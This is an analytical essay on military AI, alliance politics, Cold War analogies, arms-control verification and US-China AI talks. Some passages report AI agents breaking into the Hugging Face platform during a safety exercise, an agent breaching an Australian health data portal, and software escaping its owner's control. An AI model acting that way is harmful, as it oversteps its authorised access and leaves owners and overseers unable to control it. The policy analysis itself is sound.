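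A recent incident suggests that delegation still works when the rule is simple. Overnight on 9 to 10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down several, and allied ambassadors met later on the 10th. As with the two navies, the allies consulted after the shooting, but here pilots made the decisions and the drones were plainly inside an ally's territory. In 2026 NATO used Maven in its Steadfast Deterrence exercise to automate parts of the script and the simulated enemy's moves. The exercise tested whether AI could help staff work faster, which is easier than getting 32 governments to agree faster.

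There is less evidence about forged messages and corrupted data. In mid-2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers. The State Department called the attempt unsophisticated, and it caused no known damage. In the same period, President Trump's real demands for Greenland, which belongs to a NATO ally, did much to make Europeans doubt the United States, and it would be hard for a forged message to do more damage than that.

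Corrupted data could be a bigger problem for an alliance than for a single country, because an enemy can target the member with the weakest defences. If each of 32 members had an independent 1 percent chance a year of letting false data into a shared system, the chance of at least one doing so in a given year would be about 27.5 percent. Nobody has reported such an attack on NATO's Maven, but a successful one might go unnoticed.

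### Whether an ally can be shut out of AI

The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) why large allies tend to pay more than their share. They treated deterrence as a public good, meaning that one member's protection doesn't use up another's and the alliance cannot easily exclude a member that pays little.

Suppose that total defence spending of D dollars gives a large ally a benefit of 100 × ln(D) and a small one a benefit of 20 × ln(D). An extra dollar is worth 100/D to the large ally, so it spends until D reaches 100, where an extra dollar is worth exactly a dollar to it. At that point an extra dollar is worth 20 cents to the small ally, which therefore spends nothing. An extra dollar is worth 120/D to the two allies jointly, so the best total for them would be 120. The alliance therefore spends 20 too little, and the large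 ally pays for all of it. Olson and Zeckhauser found a milder version of this pattern in 1964 figures for NATO, whose larger economies tended to devote larger shares of their income to defence.

AI resembles a public good in that one ally's use leaves no less for the others, but its owner can often exclude them. A second copy of a targeting program costs almost nothing, but the owner can cut off access to it, as with rented chips. In March 2025, the United States showed how quickly a partner can lose access when it suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week to pressure the Ukrainian government. US treaty allies took note, although Ukraine was not one of them.

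If the large ally in the example can exclude the small one, it can make the small one pay for access. Access is worth 20 × ln(100), or about 92, to the small ally. Alone, the small ally would spend 20 and have a net benefit of about 40, so it would pay up to 52 for access, more than half the cost of the whole system. It might instead offer data about a neighbour that the large ally cannot easily observe.

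Such a threat would reduce free-riding, but it would also make allies more afraid of abandonment and, as with chips, encourage them to build substitutes such as Arcadia. NATO has tried to reduce this fear by running its version of Maven on its own servers and controlling the updates, but the software would still become outdated if Palantir stopped developing it.

How an ally benefits from AI depends on who operates it. If the United States uses AI to find enemy ships and sink them itself, its allies behind the same front benefit whether or not they have paid, as they would from a nuclear umbrella. Allies that need the software to aim their own missiles can lose access to it in the middle of a war.

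### The American promise to Japan

Japan has relied on an American promise of nuclear protection for more than 60 years. The Arms Control Association's *Japan, U.S. Bolster Extended Deterrence* explains that the 1960 security treaty commits the United States to defend Japan with all its forces, including nuclear ones. Japan could have either of the fears Snyder describes, being abandoned by its ally or being drawn into its ally's war. An American president might not risk a nuclear attack on Los Angeles to defend Tokyo, or might start a nuclear war from bases on Japanese soil.

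In December 2024 the two governments announced their first Guidelines for Extended Deterrence. The announcement, in U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Guidelines for Extended Deterrence* (2024), says that they strengthen existing procedures for consultation and communication, and cover the public messages that the two allies send to deter others. It doesn't mention AI. The guidelines themselves are secret. A Yomiuri Shimbun report, *Japan, US to Communicate on Possible Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), drew on unnamed Japanese officials to describe them:

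- Japan can pass on its views about possible American use of nuclear weapons, in peacetime or in a crisis.
- It does so through the Alliance Coordination Mechanism, a set of committees that the two countries created in 2015 and that ministers can join if necessary.
- The president still makes the final decision.

According to the newspaper, no earlier document had given Japan this right. It is more than Attlee obtained in 1950, although the president can still ignore Japan's views. The Liberty Times' *美日延伸嚇阻對話 劍指中俄核武威脅* (2026) reports that the two countries discussed the guidelines again in February 2026 and held a tabletop exercise. The United States repeated its nuclear commitment in June, according to Gokmen's *Japan seeks US dialogue with China, Russia* (2026).

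Committees can help if a crisis builds over days, but not in the last minute before a machine fires. Oktenli suggests adding an annex on autonomous weapons that would settle in advance how the allies tell each other about an engagement, review it and, if necessary, back down from it. Japan and the United States have some reason to do this soon, because Japan joined the AUKUS partners in July 2025 to practise sending instructions to an underwater vehicle.

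### Whether AI makes the promise more believable

Lin-Greenberg left open whether faster, AI-driven warfare would make it easier or harder to deter rivals and reassure allies. No study seems to have settled this, but looking at what a guarantor would lose by fighting gives some idea of the answer. Suppose the United States values defending an ally at 100. If it fought with crewed ships and aircraft, it would lose 60, mostly in lives, and run a 5 percent risk of a nuclear war, which it counts as a loss of 1,000. The total expected loss is 110, so it stays out. If uncrewed weapons cut the loss from the fighting itself to 20, the total falls to 70 and it fights. If those weapons also speed up the war so much that the nuclear risk rises to 10 percent, the total is 120 and it stays out again.

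Cheap drones should make American help more believable in a small clash, where the nuclear risk is low. A rival might still doubt that the United States would fight a larger war after losing only machines. Schelling thought an attack on Berlin would probably lead to a larger war because Western troops stationed there would die in the first attack. The United States has more than 50,000 troops in Japan who deter attack in a similar way, and replacing many of them with drones would weaken that deterrent.

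AI could also strengthen the American promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons by helping to protect American cities. In the Cold War, the United States aimed many of its weapons at Soviet nuclear forces, partly because a president who could limit Soviet retaliation would risk less by defending Europe. AI that found China's mobile missile launchers or improved missile defence would have the same effect. It would reassure Tokyo and alarm Beijing because China could do less damage in retaliation, and by Ellsberg's reasoning it would give both sides a stronger incentive to strike first in a crisis. Automating the response would make the promise harder to break, but would risk the accidents that worry critics of the dead hand.

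For now, allies' doubts seem to have more to do with American politics than with technology. Better software won't remove a Japanese official's doubts about whether President Trump wants to help. A paper from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, advises watching how Trump's negotiations over Ukraine affect the credibility of American alliances.

### Whether alliances prevent war

In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds examined disputes between 1816 and 1944 and separated alliances by what their members had promised. A state was less likely to face a military challenge if another state had promised to defend it, and more likely to start a dispute if an ally had promised to join it in attacking or to stay neutral. Leeds and Jesse Johnson later extended the data to 2001 and found that defence pacts made attacks less likely without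 making their members more aggressive, which is evidence against general fears of entrapment.

Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers disputed the result in *Do Alliances Really Deter?* (2015). They compared states before and after they formed alliances and found no general deterrent effect. Before 1945, conflict tended to increase after states formed alliances, while in the nuclear age there were some signs that alliances helped prevent it. Leeds and Johnson replied that this method covers only the years around an alliance's formation, and that a defence pact may deter for decades afterwards.

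The dispute is hard to settle because states don't form alliances at random. A state that expects an attack has the most reason to look for an ally, so alliances can appear to cause the danger that produced them. But a powerful state may promise to defend only countries it expects to be safe, which makes its promises look more effective than they are.

Selection also distorts estimates of how often allies keep their word. In 1980 Alan Sabrosky found that allies fought alongside their partners in only 27 percent of the cases in which war tested the alliance. Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell (2000) checked what each treaty required and found that states had met their obligations about 75 percent of the time. Even that figure may be too low for alliances in general, because rivals prefer to attack states whose allies look unreliable.

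Suppose 80 of 100 alliances are completely reliable and each of the other 20 has a 30 percent chance of holding. If all 100 were tested, 86 would hold on average. But if rivals attack 2 members of the reliable alliances and 10 members of the weak ones, allies will help in only about 5 of the 12 wars, or 42 percent.

There is little direct evidence that allies have entrapped the United States. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015), Michael Beckley examined 188 military disputes involving the United States between 1948 and 2010 and found only five in which allies had arguably drawn it in, including the Vietnam War and the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954. American leaders usually avoided entrapment by exploiting loopholes in their promises, restraining the ally, or using the ally's objections as an excuse to do less. All of these methods take time, and none of the 188 disputes involved an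 ally's weapon that had already fired without human approval.

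## Where the comparison with the Cold War holds and where it fails

Political scientists can test claims about alliances on hundreds of disputes, but for deterrence between nuclear superpowers they have little more than one case, the Cold War. Analysts who use the Cold War to judge an AI arms race are reasoning by analogy, so their conclusions depend on how similar the two cases are and whether the similarities are relevant.

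### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history or theory for lessons about governing AI. She searched academic databases and the open web for articles and reports in English, then followed up their references. To qualify, a work had to focus on AI, engage seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. She found lessons in four areas:

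- the early years of fission, when scientists tried to keep their research secret and governments discussed international control of the bomb
- international security, including deterrence, technology races and limits on who can get the key materials
- institutions and treaties, above all whether AI needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency
- safety regulation at home, where nuclear power offers examples of risk limits, liability rules and accident reporting

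Critics of the analogy list ways AI differs from a nuclear bomb. Hatz answers that an analogy can be useful even where the cases differ. Analysts can take precise terms from nuclear history, learn from policies that failed, and use it to make radical proposals easier to discuss.

Her sample favours this conclusion, because researchers who saw nothing to learn from nuclear history had little reason to write works that would qualify for her review. She also left out works that argue for extending existing law to AI weapons or military decision support, so her review is a better guide to AI governance in general than to drones.

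Still, her claim holds for one of her own examples. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a powerful system, because their ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States, using a design its spies had obtained. Much of the delay came from finding uranium and making plutonium.

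A spy who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. This difference from the Soviet bomb project strengthens Ord's warning. But analysts can draw this conclusion only because historians know what delayed the Soviet bomb, which lets analysts check whether AI has a similar obstacle. They could not estimate how long a lead in AI would last from the four-year delay alone.

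### A technology with many uses

Most scholars in Hatz's review share Scharre's view that AI has too many uses for the competition as a whole to be an arms race, but they accept that there could be an arms race in military AI. Defenders of the analogy reply that nuclear technology also has civilian uses, and that governments still restricted nuclear weapons.

Physics made nuclear controls easier to set and verify. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while bombs typically need about 90 percent. Inspectors can measure enrichment, and uranium at a given percentage will be as useful for a bomb in fifty years as it is now.

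For AI, the nearest equivalent is the amount of computing used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would rule out some training runs of a size that developers have already completed.

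This limit would weaken over time. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result every year, then after three years a run at the limit could match one that takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations today, twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict some research on algorithms, which would be far more intrusive than measuring uranium.

Limiting AI would also require countries to give up more. A country that gives up nuclear weapons can keep its nuclear power stations, but one that limits AI training may lose medical and scientific advances along with military ones. The nuclear comparison works best for narrow limits that spare civilian uses, such as keeping AI out of the decision to launch a missile.

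### When companies own the technology

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies build the leading AI models. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argue that competing companies may give too little weight to national interests, as reported in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

In early 2026 the Pentagon made a similar complaint about Anthropic. It wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that a judge later blocked. OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the Pentagon.

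During the dispute, a Chinese planner who wanted to know what American weapons might do on their own had to consider a company's terms of use as well as government policy. But Anthropic's refusal had a limited effect on American power because another company was ready to supply a comparable model.

Private companies were also important in the Cold War. They built American bombers and missiles, lobbied for more of them, and ran nuclear weapons laboratories. The government could not always make industry obey. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later.

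The biggest change since the Cold War is in who pays for research. The federal government funded about two-thirds of American research and development in 1964, compared with roughly a fifth in recent years. Missile makers had few customers besides the government, whereas AI companies can earn most of their money from civilians, so they can better afford to turn the Pentagon down.

This change began during the Cold War. In 1962 the American government bought all the integrated circuits the country produced, but by 1968 it was buying only about 37 percent. Chipmakers are therefore a better Cold War precedent for AI companies than the builders of nuclear weapons.

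An AI company can cause an international incident by accident, and even chipmakers are a poor guide to that problem. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

A US AI company's software could attack another country without orders from Washington, whereas no Cold War contractor launched a missile at another country from its own factory. The government attacked would have to work out whether Washington ordered it. Deterrence also depends on assurances, and Washington can't convincingly promise that software won't attack when the company that owns it has failed to control it. Companies may act less independently of the government in China, where the Communist Party has more ways to direct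 them, but software can escape a state's control too.

### How inspectors verified a missile treaty

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. They checked each other's compliance like this:

1. Each country gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers and the sites where it kept them.
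2. In the summer of 1988, inspectors visited the sites and compared what they found with the lists.
3. Inspectors watched each country burn, crush or blow up its missiles. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692.
4. Inspectors could return at short notice, at first up to 20 times a year. They named the site they wanted to see only after they had arrived in the country.
5. American inspectors lived next to a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what came out of its gates. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.
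6. Satellites watched everything else, and the treaty barred both countries from interfering with them.

The Soviet Union was still allowed the SS-25, a longer-range missile that looked the same from outside as the banned SS-20 but carried one warhead instead of three. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors could tell the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was easier to verify because it banned an entire class of missile, so finding a single one would have proved a violation. Inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and withdrew in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Anyone who proposes arms control as a model for AI has to explain why so few of these agreements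 remain in force.

### What inspectors could count for AI

| What inspectors might look for | Could they count it? |
|---|---|
| Data centres | Mostly, because large ones have visible buildings, cooling equipment and power lines |
| Advanced chips | Largely, if the few factories that make them keep honest records, but smuggled chips are hard to find |
| Power use | Yes for large sites, but small ones look like ordinary businesses |
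| Model weights | No, because a copy can fit on a portable drive |
| Military purpose of software | Rarely, because the same program can guide an ambulance or a missile |

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would ban groups of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster of that size poses little threat.

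A thousand hidden chips would reach that point in 23 days. They would need about 1.5 megawatts, including cooling, which is what a small factory might use. They would cost about $31 million, scaling up from the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 chips. Inspectors looking for unusual power use would probably miss such a site, so they would have to know where the chips went after they were made. Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records with intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

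Limits on training also do little to restrict the models an army already has. A drone can carry its software on a single small chip, and nobody can tell from the casing whether the drone will wait for a human order. AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector. Fujimoto and Benz note that researchers still have no accepted method for predicting a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe adding a second processor to each AI chip, inside a casing that reveals tampering. This processor could prove how the chip had been used or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Neither government would trust a processor designed by the other, so each could supply one, and the chip would shut down if the two processors' outputs didn't match.

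Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they tested 1 in 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 faulty chips. The chance would rise to 99 percent with 5,000 faulty chips but fall to about 10 percent with 100. Random testing therefore suits violations that need many chips, such as training a large model in secret. Aarne and Petrie warn that stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised chip, which the sample would almost certainly miss.

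### Three inspections or seven

A government also has to decide how much uncertainty it can accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the early 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but visiting the site to check would also give inspectors a chance to spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the United States wanted seven.

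Suppose, for illustration, that one secret test a year is hidden among 20 suspicious tremors. Three inspections would have a 15 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 35 percent chance. If better instruments cut the suspicious tremors to 10, three inspections would have a 30 percent chance, so science could close most of the gap. But each government would still have to judge what chance was good enough. Daley describes both figures, three inspections and seven, as political judgments.

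Talks on banning all nuclear tests failed, and the treaty signed later in 1963 banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which countries could detect without inspecting each other's territory. The superpowers went on testing underground for decades. A limit that covered only very large data centres might similarly push AI projects into smaller ones.

Daley thinks the problems of verifying an AI deal make each other worse. Records of chip use that reassure a rival may also reveal how a company trains its models. If AI makes inspectors better at analysing those records, they will catch more cheating but also learn more secrets, so the country under inspection will want to hand over less. Politicians who oppose the deal can then point to whatever remains uncertain.

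Hatz's review also cites the researcher Mauricio Baker, who is more hopeful. He argues that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification was, but that governments would have to focus on physical things such as chips and develop the methods in advance. Baker and Daley may both be right, since a check can work technically and still reveal more than a government will accept.

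Daley considers a more modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without limiting their size. This would give each country warning of what the other was doing. But he concedes that a country that expects a short lead to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival. Some Cold War treaties depended on both sides accepting that neither would get decisively ahead, and it isn't clear that either government accepts this about AI.

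### Where talks between the United States and China stand

The two governments have so far agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion at that round of trade talks the first of its kind.

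Presidents Trump and Xi approved a regular dialogue and an incident channel days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints slightly different accounts from the two governments. The United States promised another exchange on "Super Intelligence" by November, and China promised an exchange on AI in November.

On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange went beyond this meeting.

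The main result was a spoken commitment. Bessent told an interviewer the next day that both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but vaguer, because nobody has defined a major operation. A single drone firing on a patrol boat might not count as one.

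VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that the commitment did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the commitment would work in practice. The two countries have not yet exchanged lists, which was the first step under the INF Treaty.

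The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. But the hotline connected governments that controlled their own missiles. With AI, a company may have to tell its government about an incident before the government can tell anyone else. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need to require companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

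Such rules would not help if the company didn't know what its agents had done. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack says the attack ended on 13 July, and the company found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, a channel between governments could have gone unused for a week.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami in December. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. According to VOA, he told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

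### Why the Cold War stayed cold

The Cold War was only partly peaceful, though people who want to copy its methods usually assume that those methods kept the peace. Wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people, and Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea. Having nuclear weapons did not always prevent fighting. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, when both countries had the bomb, although China's arsenal was still tiny.

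The superpowers also came close to disaster before the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

A long peace is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Forty-two years passed between the first Soviet bomb test and the end of the Soviet Union. If the risk of nuclear war had been 2 percent in each of those years, the chance of avoiding one throughout would still have been 43 percent. At 5 percent a year, it would have been 12 percent. The record rules out a very high risk, but it is consistent with both a fairly safe system and a more dangerous one that was lucky.

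Historians and political scientists also disagree about why the superpowers avoided war. John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons had made little difference, because both countries had already learned from the Second World War how destructive another great war would be. Each explanation suggests a different danger in an AI arms race.

| Explanation | Why the superpowers did not fight each other | Main danger it suggests for the AI arms race |
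|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation | Neither could expect to survive a nuclear war | AI that makes a first strike look possible |
| Memory of the Second World War | Leaders already dreaded another great war | Leaders who expect a war of machines to be cheap |
| Settled borders | Neither claimed the other's land, and both came to accept a divided Europe | A dispute over territory, such as Taiwan |
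| Luck | Several accidents and misjudgments happened to end well | More crises, with less time to correct mistakes |

These explanations can all be partly true. The threat of retaliation probably helped prevent war, since both governments were visibly careful around each other's nuclear forces. But if settled borders mattered as much, a Chinese-American balance as secure as the Soviet-American one would still leave a greater risk of war, because Beijing and Washington disagree about Taiwan.

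### What a six-month lead would be worth

Fujimoto and Benz use the nuclear analogy partly because AI researchers already know it, and because several analogies at once would clutter their argument. These are good reasons for a short paper, but they don't show that the comparison is right. Other analogies can give very different answers to the same question. For instance, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped AI development on its own, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, but how much such a lead matters depends heavily on what AI most resembles.

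If AI is like electricity, a six-month lead is worth almost nothing. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the power in American factories in 1899. They supplied more than half by 1919, after owners had rebuilt their factories around them. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power from such technologies more by spreading them through the economy than by inventing them first. An armed force that took ten years to retrain its officers would waste a six-month lead in software. The electricity analogy is little help with crises, though, because electrification never made countries fear a surprise attack.

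In cyber operations, a lead is often knowledge of a flaw in a rival's software, and it lasts until the rival fixes the flaw. A six-month lead could therefore be very valuable to a country that is ready to attack, but worth little otherwise. Past cyber operations also suggest that rivals can constantly harm each other without going to war. But most of that harm is theft or disruption, and a drone that kills sailors is more likely to bring a military response.

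Cyber operations also offer a precedent for the promise made in Shenzhen. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, although one of them found that the decline had begun in 2014. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. A promise without inspections may have changed behaviour for a while, but even that is uncertain because the decline may have started before the promise was made.

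The naval race between Britain and Germany is the most worrying precedent. HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906, faster and more heavily armed than any earlier battleship. Germany's first equivalent followed in October 1909, giving Britain a lead of almost three years. But the new design also made Britain's large fleet of older battleships much less valuable, which gave Germany a better chance of catching up. AI weapons could likewise make American aircraft carriers much less valuable, even if the United States builds the best of those weapons first.

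The Anglo-German naval race also resembles the AI race in ways that the Cold War does not. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other, and private companies had a stake in the outcome. H. H. Mulliner, who ran a British arms company, warned the government that Germany's Krupp was expanding its capacity to make naval guns. In 1909 the British Admiralty feared that Germany could have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and Britain ordered eight more of its own. Germany turned out to have nine. Although battleships take years to build and are impossible to hide, the British had overestimated the German fleet, much as the United States later overestimated Soviet missiles in the "missile gap".

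By 1912 Germany was giving priority to its army, and Britain was still clearly ahead at sea. The two countries went to war in 1914 after a crisis in the Balkans that was unrelated to their naval rivalry.
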